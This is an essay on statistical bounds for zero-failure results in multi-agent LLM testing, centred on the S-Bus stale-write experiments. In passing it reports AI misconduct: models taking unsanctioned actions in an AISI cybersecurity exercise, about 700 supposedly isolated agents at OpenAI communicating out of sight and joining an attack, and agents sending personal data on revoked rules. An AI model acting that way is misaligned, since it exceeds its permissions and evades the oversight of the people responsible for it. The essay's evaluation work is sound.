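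In Exp. Workload-B, four GPT-4o-mini agents designed a data pipeline together. Each owned one component (ingestion, transformation, storage or monitoring) but read all four, because the storage design depends on the output format of the transformation step. Khan ran 40 trials with the check and 40 without it, spread over eight subject areas such as healthcare and gaming. A counter on the server recorded each write that relied on an outdated version of another component. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits (92%) were stale, compared with 0 of 638 with it.

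The 590 failures make the zero meaningful because they show that the workload produced conflicts and that the counter could detect them. On its own, the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the description, the counter also registers stale writes that S-Bus later rejects. But S-Bus rejected 14 to 16 writes per trial, about 600 in total, and the published count is zero, so the 638 appear to include only accepted writes. This fits the design, since 40 trials with four agents and four steps allow at most 640. The counter and the check also make the same comparison using the same log, so a write that passes the check will almost automatically count as clean, and an error in the log would affect both.

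The control arm also helps when nobody can count the exposures directly. If a share c of unprotected trials fail, n protected trials contain about n × c exposures, and the bound per exposure is about 3/(nc). In Exp. CSV, Khan injected 9,304 stale reads of other records with the check on, saw no corruption, and reported a bound of 0.032%. With the check off, only 56–62% of cases ended in corruption. If the same share applies to the protected arm, about 5,200 to 5,800 of the injections could have done harm, which gives a bound of 0.05% to 0.06% per such injection. This calculation treats c as known and equal in both arms, which is reasonable when the arms differ only in whether the check is on.

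Testers also need to check that the backend accepts fresh writes, because one that rejected every write would never accept a stale one. Exp. SR mixed stale and fresh writes over 200 trials, and S-Bus rejected every stale write and accepted every fresh one. Khan gives an upper limit of 3.0%, which is what the Rule of Three gives for 100 trials. That would be the right denominator if half of the 200 trials used stale writes, since the others could not have produced an accepted stale write.

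When the control arm also shows zero failures, the trials may have been unable to reveal a difference. In Exp. Dedicated-Shard, a language model judge rated the agents' combined work coherent in all 300 protected runs and all 300 unprotected runs. Khan concludes that the check is neutral for the quality of the work in this setting. But the result would have been the same if stale reads couldn't harm these particular tasks, or if the judge failed to detect the harm. Each arm supports an upper bound of 1% on the rate at which this judge labels work incoherent. The experiment doesn't show how the check would perform on tasks where stale data causes incoherence.

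### Failures that the detector misses

Suppose a detector catches a share s of the failures that occur and never raises a false alarm. A trial then produces a *recorded* failure with probability p × s, so the chance of an empty record is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(ns)

A detector that catches half of all failures doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth multiplies it by ten.

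The tester has to measure s, usually by planting known failures, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose a detector finds 40 of 50 planted failures. Using the observed 80% gives a bound of 3.75/n, but the true share could be lower. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for each of the two estimates. The exact lower limit for s is then 66%, the numerator rises from 3 to 3.69, and the bound becomes 5.6/n. This bound still assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

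Many agent evaluations use a language model as the judge, and its error rates enter the calculation in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. As a failure detector, this judge would have s = 0.7, giving a bound of about 4.3/n. It would also raise false alarms, and 30 sound runs would all pass only about 4% of the time. Hundreds of clean verdicts with no reported failures would therefore be a reason to doubt that the measured error rates apply to the runs being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes the judge's error rates, with confidence intervals, in its checklist of what an evaluation should report.

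A better detector can find failures that normal use doesn't reveal. *Elle* (2020) presents a program that searches a database's transaction history for cycles, which are groups of transactions that could not have run one after another in any order. It found anomalies in every database that its developers had checked by then. Jepsen's *PostgreSQL 12.3* (2020) reports an anomaly of the same general type in the SERIALIZABLE setting, which Khan later used for the PostgreSQL backend. Concurrent inserts and updates could leave two transactions unaware of each other's effects. The bug had apparently been present since version 9.1 introduced the current implementation of that setting. It went unnoticed for years because applications don't usually check whether their transactions could have run one after another in some order.

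A more recent case shows that failures need checking too. In May 2026, Kingsbury's *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* reported an apparent violation in PostgreSQL 18.4 that appeared about once every 20 seconds. Kingsbury was fairly confident that the test used the isolation setting correctly, and lowering the setting produced very different anomalies, which served as a control of sorts. But the test applied the setting only to transactions with more than one operation. Single operations ran at a weaker setting, and the anomaly vanished when he set the level for the whole session. The control had shown that changing the setting had an effect, but not that the setting applied to every trial.

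While investigating this false alarm, other developers found two real faults. The first involves savepoints, which let a transaction undo everything after a chosen point. If PostgreSQL detects a conflict after the savepoint and raises an error, the client can roll back to the savepoint, discard the error and commit anyway. PostgreSQL could also miss a conflict when an insert found the row already present and wrote nothing. Borodin (2026), in *Possible G2 anomaly at SERIALIZABLE (SSI, doom-before-error)*, tracks a patch for the savepoint problem that was still waiting for a committer on 1 October. A benchmark that uses neither savepoints nor inserts that skip existing rows has no exposures to either fault, however many conflicts it creates.

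### Reads that the server cannot see

S-Bus can check only the reads it logs, and it logs a read when an agent requests a record over HTTP. An agent that reuses a record from earlier in its conversation makes no new request, so S-Bus misses that read. In Exp. PH-2, Khan searched 8,400 steps of agent work for the names of records and found 128,622 reads. Only 26.1% were visible to the server within the same step. The hidden share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten task areas. It is probably an underestimate, because the search missed any record that an agent used without naming it.

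The formula assumes that every failure has the same chance of detection, which isn't true here. S-Bus blocks stale writes that rest on visible reads, so any stale writes it accepts will mostly rest on hidden reads, which the counter can't detect. The zero therefore gives no bound on the rate of those failures, and it would be a mistake to set s to 0.261 and roughly quadruple the bound.

Khan replies that the log covers a whole session. If an agent requests a record at step 5 and relies on its memory of that record at step 12, the read is hidden at step 12, but the log still holds the version from step 5, and S-Bus checks that version before accepting the write. In a rerun with 16,800 paired step logs, agents listed the records they had used. They had requested 44.3% of these in the same step and another 55.5% earlier in the session, so the log covered 99.8%. This answers much of the objection,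 although one passage in the paper defines a hidden read as one with no request anywhere in the session. The log could not recover any such reads, so the figures only make sense if "hidden" means not requested in the same step.

The agents' lists are unreliable, however. In a related experiment, a language model judged that 32% of the claimed uses were unfounded, and a human annotator put the figure at 49%. False claims lengthen the lists without creating gaps in the log, so they don't support Khan's conclusion that the log covers less than 70% of the records the agents really used. Suppose agents list 1,000 records but really used only 680 of them, and the log lacks two of the 1,000. Even if both missing records are among the 680, the log covers 678 of those 680. Gaps would come from records that influenced an agent but never appeared on its list. Khan acknowledges that such omissions are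 possible but doesn't give a rate.

A complete log would still record only what the server sent, which may differ from what the model used. In Khan's Exp. SJ-v4, one agent stopped requesting the shared record after step 5 and reasoned from a copy frozen at step 0, but submitted its writes under the current version number, so S-Bus had no basis for rejecting them. In all 499 of these runs, the agent worked from outdated data, but none of its writes met the definition of an accepted stale write.

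### What the definition leaves out

An accepted stale write is a fault in the order of reads and writes, and software can detect it without understanding the text. Users mostly care whether the agents' work fits together. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) reports both kinds of result for the same system. Up to five agents edit one code file, and a conflict-free replicated data type, which merges simultaneous edits by fixed rules, ensures that every copy ends up identical. Edits never need manual merging, so the rate of character-level conflicts is 0% by design.

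The merged code can still be wrong. Two agents may declare the same variable, or one may use a type that another has changed. Pugachev inspected 60 of 600 runs by hand and reports such semantic conflicts at a rate of about 5–10%. The same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Any average of those two figures would be at least 20%, so perhaps the figures use different units. The overall rate is therefore uncertain, but even a few duplicate declarations show that code can merge without conflicts and still contain semantic ones.

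Preventing one kind of failure can make another more common. In Khan's Exp. Shared-State, four agents wrote to one shared record, such as a portfolio plan. In one contradiction, an agent set the share of equities at 65% and another set it at 60%. With the check on, rejected agents tried again, more contributions survived, and a language model judge found contradictions in all 90 runs. It found them in 77 of 90 runs with the check off, when later writes erased earlier ones. Khan had not validated the judge against people, so the exact rates should be treated with caution. Still, a report of "no failures" from this system would mislead readers who thought it covered contradictions, and Khan advises against using S-Bus for this type of work.

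### When there are several kinds of failure

A tester concerned about several kinds of failure can count a trial as failed if any of them occurs. After n independent trials with no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the probability that a trial fails. No single kind of failure can be more likely than failure of any kind, so the bound applies to every kind at once. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds there are, as long as the detector would have caught them.

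The calculation changes if some kinds of failure occurred and the tester wants a bound for those that did not. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the standard correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among all k possible kinds, so the bound becomes −ln(0.05/k)/n. With ten kinds, it is 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

Correcting only for the kinds of failure that remain unseen can push the error rate well above the nominal 5%. Suppose ten kinds of failure arise independently, each at a rate just above 3/n, so that each has a 5% chance of staying unseen. Exactly one of them will stay unseen about 32% of the time, and a tester who then applies the ordinary Rule of Three to that kind will report a bound that is too low. The error rate rises because the tester chooses which kind to examine after seeing the data, and that choice favours kinds that stayed unseen by luck.

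Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, look for the tightest bound that remains valid after this selection. They bound the rate of the most common kind that has not yet appeared, assuming that each trial can show several kinds and that the kinds occur independently. Their method replaces the total number of kinds with an effective number, estimated from how often each kind appeared. Kinds that appeared often add almost nothing to this number, so in large samples the bound approaches the naive correction's bound, with an allowance for the estimation. They also prove that no method valid for all possible rates can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

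This matters for agents because nobody has a complete list of the ways they can fail. Colombi and colleagues show that if the number of kinds of failure is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on n alone, because there could always be enough kinds that a fairly common one goes unobserved. A valid bound then has to use the observed counts and assume that the rates of all kinds add up to a finite number. A tester who has observed no failures of any kind avoids the problem by bounding the total failure rate.

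### Model-checked states are not trials

Khan also reports zero violations in 20,763,484 states of a mathematical model of S-Bus. Applying the Rule of Three to this count would be meaningless, even though dividing 3 by the number of states would give a bound of 1.4 × 10^-7, far below any from the experiments.

A model checker is a program that starts from a system's initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. A state is a snapshot of the model that includes the current version of each record and what each agent has read. The checker visits each distinct state once, however often real agents would reach it. Because it doesn't sample states at random, there is no failure rate to estimate from them.

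Within its limits, an exhaustive search supports a stronger conclusion than any number of random trials. It is certain to find a single violation of the safety rule among 20 million reachable states, which a random test would probably miss. Khan's search covered every reachable state with three agents, three records and a cap on version numbers, and it showed that the violation is impossible in that model. A run with four agents and tighter caps covered another 2.8 million states. A separate machine-checked proof, which assumes one basic axiom, extends the main safety properties to any number of agents.

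The model limits what the search can show. It leaves out hidden reads, which the server cannot see, and Khan has no proof that the Rust program behaves as the model does. The search would therefore miss a mistake in the code, a misconfigured database or a proxy that reorders requests. Tests of the running program can catch those faults, and exposures in those tests count in the usual way. Modelers can also add something like a control arm. Khan's model of the three-server version deliberately allows the leader to fail before it has copied a logged read to the other servers. The checker found a path from such a failure to an unchecked write, which confirms that the model can represent this type of failure.

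## When trials are not independent

The exact bound calculates the probability of seeing no failures in n trials by raising the probability of passing one trial to the power n. This is valid only if knowing the outcome of one trial would not help predict another. Suppose that one run in a hundred starts with a wrong database setting that makes all 384 of its attempts fail, and that no attempt fails in any other run. The failure rate is 1% per attempt, but a set of 90 runs will still have no failures 40% of the time, because 0.99^90 is about 0.40. Dividing 3 by the 34,560 attempts then gives an upper bound of 0.0087%, less than a hundredth of the true rate.

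In this extreme case, one attempt determines the outcome of the other 383 in its run, so n is the number of runs. Ninety runs without a failure give a bound of 3/90, or 3.3%, regardless of how many attempts each run contains.

### What the trials have in common

Attempts within a run share a task, a set of starting data, a server process and a machine. A stalled machine delays every agent at once, and if the backend loses track of a version early on, later attempts can go wrong for the same reason. Khan's formula for how many retries an agent needs treats conflicts as independent, but he warns that real conflicts come in bursts and advises operators to allow at least twice as many retries as the formula gives. He makes no such adjustment to his upper bounds on accepted stale writes.

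Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. A prompt that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others, so a test with 64 such agents doesn't produce 64 independent judgments.

Repeats of one task reuse the same text and steps. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pooling several answers to one question violates the assumption of independent draws, even though a language model may answer differently each time.

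*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes independence as a postulate and gives the usual practical argument for it, that uses of the software are rare and that the software and its surroundings return to the same state between them. Khan's harness reset the stored data before and after each run, which helps justify treating runs as independent, but it did nothing comparable between attempts in the same run.

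### Failures that arrive together

Agent failures can be concentrated in a few runs. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, attempted by seven models. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. If the actions had occurred independently, they would have been spread across about 18 runs on average.

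Some of this clustering comes from differences between the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run out of 35, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. But the actions also clustered within Mythos 5's runs, occurring in nine of them, whereas 17 independent actions would have occurred in about 14.

Clustering makes a tester more likely to see zero failures. A tester who did ten runs from the same mixture would have seen no unsanctioned action about 43% of the time, compared with 21% if the same number of actions had occurred independently. Even the number of runs may be too high a value for n here, because some agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left.

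METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a much larger case at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined one attack. Treating the 1,200 as independent trials would give a rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That interval is too narrow, because the agents influenced one another and all 700 took part in the same episode. The 58% also doesn't apply to agents in general, because the 1,200 were only those that had started communicating, out of tens of thousands.

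Observing zero failures in such a group would be just as misleading. If none of the 1,200 had joined an attack, the Rule of Three would give an upper bound of 0.25%, even though the tester had observed only one group.

Controlled experiments show clustering even when agents have no contact with one another. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested systems that store facts for agents to look up later. They loaded each system with a revoked company rule and its replacement, and recorded whether an agent then took an unsafe action that only the revoked rule allowed. For each system, they ran ten trials in each of 81 cells, one for every pairing of nine scenarios with nine models, at a temperature that lets a model's answers vary.

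In most cells, all ten trials ended the same way. When the researchers set a system called mem0 to return expired records, agents took the unsafe action in 341 of 810 trials (ten in each of 81 cells). All 341 fell in 39 cells, an average of nearly nine per cell, and the other 42 cells had none. If the trials had been independent, each with the same overall rate of unsafe actions, we would expect fewer than one of the 81 cells to have none.

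Observing no failures in one scenario was a poor guide to the failure rate in another. When the revoked rule had allowed agents to delete audit logs, they never did so in 180 trials, so the Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. When it had allowed them to send personal data to outside vendors, they did so in 170 of 180 trials. The prompt forbade the unsafe action only in the log scenario, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, more trials of that scenario would not have revealed the failures in the vendor scenario.

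Shen and colleagues also had three agents use the same store. An executor made the decision, a reviewer judged which action the rules required, and a planner considered the next request. Each chose the unsafe action in about 44% of 810 runs. If they had done so independently, all three would have been unsafe in about 8.5% of runs, but they were in 42%. The reviewer was unsafe in 96% of the runs where the executor was, and in 4% of the rest. Part of this agreement arose because the reviewer could find the executor's saved decision, but without that record the 96% fell only to 82%.

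### The design effect

Most tests fall between full independence and the extreme in which a whole run has one outcome. Survey statisticians who interview several members of one household face the same problem and use a correction called the *design effect*.

Let m be the number of attempts per run and r the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If each outcome has variance v, the variance of their total is mv, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

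mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing n by this factor gives an effective number of trials, and the bound becomes approximately

3 × [1 + (m − 1)r] / n

When r is 0, this is the ordinary Rule of Three. When r is 1, the design effect is m, and n/m is the number of runs.

A correlation of 0.01 has little effect on Khan's runs with four agents, where each run has 24 attempts and the design effect is 1.23. With 64 agents, each run has 384 attempts and the design effect is 4.83, which raises the upper bound for one backend from 8.7 × 10^-5 to about 4.2 × 10^-4. The table gives the bound per attempt for one backend, with 90 runs in each cell.

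| Correlation r | Design effect, N = 4 | Bound, N = 4 | Design effect, N = 64 | Bound, N = 64 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14% | 1 | 0.0087% |
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.17% | 4.83 | 0.042% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.46% | 39.3 | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.7% | 192.5 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 24 | 3.3% | 384 | 3.3% |

A run with 64 agents has 16 times as many attempts as a run with four, but at r = 0.5 the extra attempts barely change the bound. A run never counts as more than about 1/r independent attempts. At r = 0.01 that limit is 100, and 384 attempts count as about 80.

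Applying the design effect to a zero count is a heuristic, because the formula describes the variance of an average rather than the probability of seeing no failures. The Rule of Three may explain why it works reasonably well. When failures are rare, r is roughly the probability that one attempt fails given that another in the same run has failed. At r = 0.01, a failure in a run of 384 attempts comes with 3.83 others on average. If failures always came in groups of 4.83, observing none would make an expected count of three or more groups implausible. Three groups contain about 14.5 failures, which is a rate of 4.2 × 10^-4 over 34,560 attempts.

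Real groups of failures would vary in size. Large groups contain more of the failures, so the average group would be smaller than 4.83, and there would be more groups for the tester to notice. A beta-binomial model, in which each run has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives a bound of 2.1 × 10^-4 for the same r. The heuristic therefore tends to be cautious if r is right, but the harder problem is that r is unknown.

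### Where a value for r could come from

A tester can't estimate the correlation r from a record without failures. This correlation measures whether failures tend to occur in the same runs, and with no failures the calculation is zero divided by zero. The tester has to assume a value, take one from other data, or choose a method of counting that doesn't require r.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model for questions that come in groups, in which the assumption about correlation is a prior. With the paper's priors, 90 runs of 384 attempts each, all without failures, give a 95th percentile of about 1.7% for the failure rate, nearly 200 times the bound for independent attempts. Most of this difference comes from the prior, which has a median correlation of 0.59. The clean record raises the median to about 0.80, because strongly correlated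 attempts are more likely to produce a clean record.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence in software that has never failed than in software that has failed a few times. This can happen when a long record without failures suggests that the tests are near-copies of one another, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that they are not.

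Correlations borrowed from other data vary widely. Miller compared standard errors with and without allowing for grouping on three sets of test questions. His ratios, combined with the average group sizes, imply a correlation of about 0.5 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and about 0.3 for MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages. For RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the correlation is about 0.1. The mem0 counts imply a correlation of at least 0.76 within a cell. A default of 0.01 looks optimistic beside these figures, although none of them describes rare storage failures.

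A control arm seems a better source for estimating the correlation, since it uses the same tasks and harness. In Khan's Workload-B, 590 of 639 commits were stale with the check off. The stale totals for the eight subject areas ranged only from 71 to 75 out of about 80, a narrower spread than independent draws would normally produce. Taken at face value, this implies a correlation of zero or slightly below. Khan attributes the uniform rates to the structure of the harness, in which four agents always write to the same web of dependencies.

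But that correlation describes conflicts, and the protected arm accepts a stale write only when the check also fails. A corrupted log, for example, could let through every conflict in a run. The control arm runs without the check, so it can't show how such faults cluster. Using the control arm's r for the protected arm is reasonable only if the failures in both arms would have the same cause.

### Counting runs or tasks instead

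A tester doesn't need r if each whole run counts as one trial, which fails if any of its attempts fails. Each of Khan's cells then has 0 failures in 90 trials and an upper bound of 3.3%. This bound holds however strongly the attempts within a run depend on one another, as long as the runs are independent. It applies to the share of runs with at least one accepted stale write, and also to the average failure rate per attempt, which can't exceed that share. For the whole comparison of three backends, counting the 1,350 runs instead of individual attempts raises the published bound from 0.0015% to 0.22%.

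The per-run bound is too cautious as a limit on the failure rate per attempt when each failing run contains only one failure. With 64 agents, 3.3% of runs failing in this way would mean that only 0.0087% of attempts failed. The bound isn't too cautious for someone who needs an entire job to finish without a stale write, because a single failure is enough to spoil the run for them.

Counting by task is stricter still. Each cell repeats the same 30 tasks three times, so counting by task gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%. More repeats, agents or backends would not lower this bound, because there would still be 30 tasks.

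Whether the tester needs this bound depends on the claim. For a claim about only these 30 tasks, repeats can count separately as long as each involves fresh randomness, and the resulting bound applies to the average failure rate even if some tasks are riskier than others. If the claim extends to new tasks, the 30 tasks provide at most 30 independent draws. Miller treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population, while Shen and colleagues say that the variation they report describes their fixed grid of scenarios and models.

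For storage software, the per-task bound is probably too high. The backend handles a write the same way whatever the text means, so a stale write is more likely to depend on timing than on whether the task concerns Django or another project. For agents that make decisions, 10% may be too low, judging by the experiments on revoked rules. Khan modelled the 30 tasks on five Python projects. If tasks from the same project always had the same outcome, there would be only five independent trials, and the exact upper bound would be 45%.

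### Why clustered standard errors give zero width

Model evaluators usually deal with grouped questions by calculating *clustered standard errors*, the method that Miller recommends. Write s for the score of one item and s̄ for the average score. The square of the clustered standard error is the square of the ordinary one plus

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different items in the same cluster

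If items in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive, and the standard error grows. Miller describes the result as a sliding scale between treating every item as a separate observation and treating each cluster as a single observation. On DROP, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The clustered standard error relies on correlations estimated from the data, so it does not work when every outcome is the same. With no failures, every score equals the average, so the products of deviations used to estimate the correlations are all zero. The ordinary standard error is also zero, as in the textbook interval, so clustering makes no correction.

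Software that resamples the data has the same problem. Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a Python library whose bootstrap draws whole clusters instead of single items, which is the right approach when some items fail. With no failures, though, it produces an interval with zero width, just as the ordinary bootstrap does. Chandrahas correctly notes that Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent scores, and recommends the cluster method or another bootstrap when scores are correlated. A tester who follows that advice with a zero count will replace an interval that is too narrow with one that has no width. The remedy is to reduce each run to a single pass or fail before calculating anything, then apply the exact bound to the 90 results.

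### Does a deterministic check make dependence irrelevant?

A defender of S-Bus could object that correlation between attempts doesn't matter for a version check, because the check always gives the same answer for the same version numbers and so has no failure rate. Khan reasons similarly about Exp. ORI-Isolation, in which four agents competed for one record. With the check on, each of the 479 runs preserved all 40 contributions. He reports no statistical test because the specification fixes that number in advance, and he treats the result only as confirmation that the program follows its specification.

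The running system is nondeterministic even if the comparison is deterministic. The order in which writes arrive depends on network delays and operating system scheduling, and faults in concurrent software often appear only under particular orderings. The test therefore samples event orderings, and the tester needs to know how many different ones it has sampled.

If two agents each read and then write, their four operations can interleave in six ways. With four agents, there are 2,520 possible orderings, even if each agent reads and writes only once. A cell with 90 runs of six steps could cover at most 540 of these. It probably covers far fewer, because scripted clients that start together and send the same requests are likely to fall into the same few patterns. If the check really is deterministic, repeating an ordering in otherwise identical conditions adds no evidence. Determinism would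 therefore make dependence more important, because such repeats would be perfectly correlated.

Khan's failover test shows how this can hide a known weakness. In all 30 trials, the harness killed the leader only after S-Bus had copied its log. More trials in that order would still have missed the stale write that can get through if the leader crashes before that copy.

Testers can reach more orderings by adding random delays between reads and writes, and they can log the sequence of events to count the distinct orderings. That count can't be used directly as n in the Rule of Three, because some orderings will be much more common in real use than others. But if 90 runs produce only a dozen orderings, the tester has no good reason to divide 3 by 34,560.

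## Comparing zero counts between backends

A common mistake when comparing systems that never failed is to rank them by their upper bounds. Each bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, so the system with the most trials has the lowest bound.

It is easy to make this mistake with Khan's results for three language models. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same kind of work on S-Bus, and Khan reports no accepted stale writes in 26,400 step logs. He gives the samples as 16,800 paired logs for GPT-4o-mini and 2,400 pairs for each of the others, which adds up to only 21,600. The total is 26,400 if each of the 2,400 pairs is two logs, one with an extra monitoring program and one without, and the 16,800 already counts both logs in each pair. This would also explain why Khan prints an upper bound of 0.036% beside the 16,800 logs,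 since that is 3 divided by 8,400 pairs. Another passage still lists Haiku 4.5 as untested, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.

| Language model | Step logs | Accepted stale writes | Upper bound (3/n) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16,800 | 0 | 0.018% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4,800 | 0 | 0.063% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,800 | 0 | 0.063% |

If Khan had recorded another 12,000 logs with Haiku and found no failures, Haiku's bound would have matched GPT-4o-mini's. The bounds therefore don't show that GPT-4o-mini is 3.5 times as safe as the other two models.

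Using a point estimate instead of a bound doesn't help. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* recommends 2/(5n) for comparing treatments, but when neither sample has any failures, this is a constant divided by n, like the bound. It gives 0.0024% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0083% for Haiku, so the ratio is still 3.5.

A backend can also seem safer only because it was tested more. S-Bus, PostgreSQL and Redis each received 66,960 attempts in the three-way comparison, so all three have an upper bound of 0.0045%. S-Bus, which is Khan's own software, also handled 74,400 attempts without a failure in Exp. SCALE, which did not test the databases. Adding those attempts would lower its bound to 0.0021% and make it seem twice as safe as Redis.

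### Differences and ratios

Observing zero failures in both systems limits how far apart their failure rates can be. Neither rate can be negative, so the difference can't exceed the higher rate. After n trials without a failure, a system's rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The tester doesn't know which system has the higher rate, so the safe choice for n is the smaller sample size. If the true difference were larger than about 3/n, the worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of completing its trials without a failure.

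The failure rate with Haiku can therefore exceed the rate with GPT-4o-mini by at most 0.063 percentage points, and fall below it by at most 0.018 points. If the attempts are independent, the rates for any two of the three backends differ by at most 4.5 × 10^-5, or 0.0045 points.

Observing zero failures on both backends doesn't limit the ratio of their failure rates. Suppose that Redis accepted one stale write in 100,000 attempts and PostgreSQL one in a billion. Redis would fail 10,000 times as often, but there would still be about a 51% chance of seeing no failures on either backend in 66,960 attempts each. At a million writes a day, Redis would accept about ten stale writes a day and PostgreSQL about one every three years.

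A common workaround is to add half a failure to each sample to avoid dividing by zero. For two samples of equal size with no failures, the estimated ratio is then 1, with a 95% interval from about 1/50 to 50. That interval is practically the same with 100 trials per system as with a million, so it reflects the added halves rather than the data. With unequal samples, the workaround repeats the ranking mistake, giving an estimate that Haiku is 3.5 times as likely to fail as GPT-4o-mini.

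### Parity needs a margin

A significance test can't distinguish two backends that both had zero failures. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small counts, takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how unusual their split between the backends is. With no failures, only one split is possible, so the p-value is 1 however many trials each backend had. "No significant difference" is therefore not evidence that the backends are equally safe. In tests of three stale writes, a backend that accepts half of all stale writes would still show zero failures one time in eight, the same result as a perfect backend.

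To claim parity, a tester has to choose a margin, the largest difference in failure rates that would not matter in practice. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that system A is worse than B by more than the margin and one to rule out the reverse. When both counts are zero, both tests succeed if each system had at least 3/margin trials. A margin of one percentage point requires 300 trials per system without a failure, and a margin of 0.001 percentage points requires 300,000.

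The tester must fix the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because any two systems with no observed failures can be called equivalent if the margin is wide enough. After ten trials of each system without a failure, a tester could choose a margin of 30 percentage points and declare them equivalent.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, declared a margin in advance, but for token use instead of safety. Protected agents could use up to 10% more or fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, than unprotected ones. Two comparisons met this standard. In another, the protected agents used about 8% more tokens, which was within the margin, but the interval reached 12.6%, so Khan could not claim equivalence. On a third workload, the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of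 less than about 290 tokens, so Khan calls that comparison underpowered and doesn't treat it as a tie.

The *S-Bus* preprint claims "safety parity" for its three backends without stating a margin. If the attempts are independent, the data support a margin of 0.0045 percentage points. At a million writes a day, one backend could still accept up to 45 more stale writes a day than another. An operator who could tolerate a difference of only one a day would need 3 million attempts without a failure on each backend. If all attempts within a run share one outcome, each backend has only 450 independent trials, and the margin grows to 0.67 percentage points.

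Exp. PG-Contention is a better basis for the claim because the three-way comparison contained no conflicts. Khan reports 427,308 conflicts in PG-Contention, totaled across all three backends. If each backend rejected a third of them, their failure rates per conflict differ by at most 0.0021 percentage points. With eight or more agents, the backends' conflict rates were within one percentage point of each other, so their tests were similar.

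In both experiments, Khan tested each database together with an adapter. The Redis adapter has to specify which records Redis should watch, and a mistake there could let stale writes through even if Redis worked perfectly. A team that writes its own adapter therefore can't rely on Khan's result of zero observed failures.

A tie on failures supports the reviewers who told Khan that an ordinary database would give the same protection. His better arguments are that S-Bus needs no adapter and is faster. In the original comparison, Redis took nearly twice as long as S-Bus, and PostgreSQL took 13 to 15.5 times as long. But when he rewrote the adapters in Rust, the language of S-Bus, throughput was about the same on all three backends with 16 or more agents, so much of the speed advantage seems to have come from the original Python adapters.

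### What a pooled zero can hide

A bound for pooled samples applies only to the weighted average of their failure rates, which can hide large differences between them. In the second preprint, Khan ran GPT-4o agents through six scenarios based on published examples for developers, with 100 sessions of each. Stale reads occurred in 90 of the 600 sessions, or 15%. All 90 came from the one scenario in which agents shared a workspace, so the observed rate was 90% in that scenario and zero in the other five.

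When every cell has zero failures, we can't detect such differences from the counts. The pooled bound for the 200,880 attempts allows three expected failures. If all three belonged to PostgreSQL with four agents, which received only 2,160 attempts, its failure rate would be 0.14%, or 93 times the pooled bound. The 638 clean commits in Workload-B give a pooled bound of 0.47%, but only 78 of them came from the healthcare tasks, where the bound is 3.8%.

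Pooling is reasonable if the tester has a reason besides the zeros to expect equal failure rates, for example that the backend runs the same comparison whatever the task is about. The tester can't infer equal rates from the zeros, because a test for differences between cells requires some failures.

Pooling can also credit a language model that never faced the hazard. Khan's 120 sessions with withdrawn plans came from an experiment with three agents. A planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could then withdraw it. If the supervisor withdrew the plan, the protected system also had to remove the executor's result. Khan ran 200 sessions on each of three models and replayed them with and without the protection.

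| Language model | Plans withdrawn in 200 sessions | Results wrongly kept, protected | Results wrongly kept, unprotected | Upper bound, protected (3/n) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 89 | 0 | 89 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 0 | 31 | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Pooled | 120 | 0 | 120 | 2.5% |

Khan describes the result as covering three model families, but Haiku's supervisor never withdrew a plan, so all the evidence comes from the other two.

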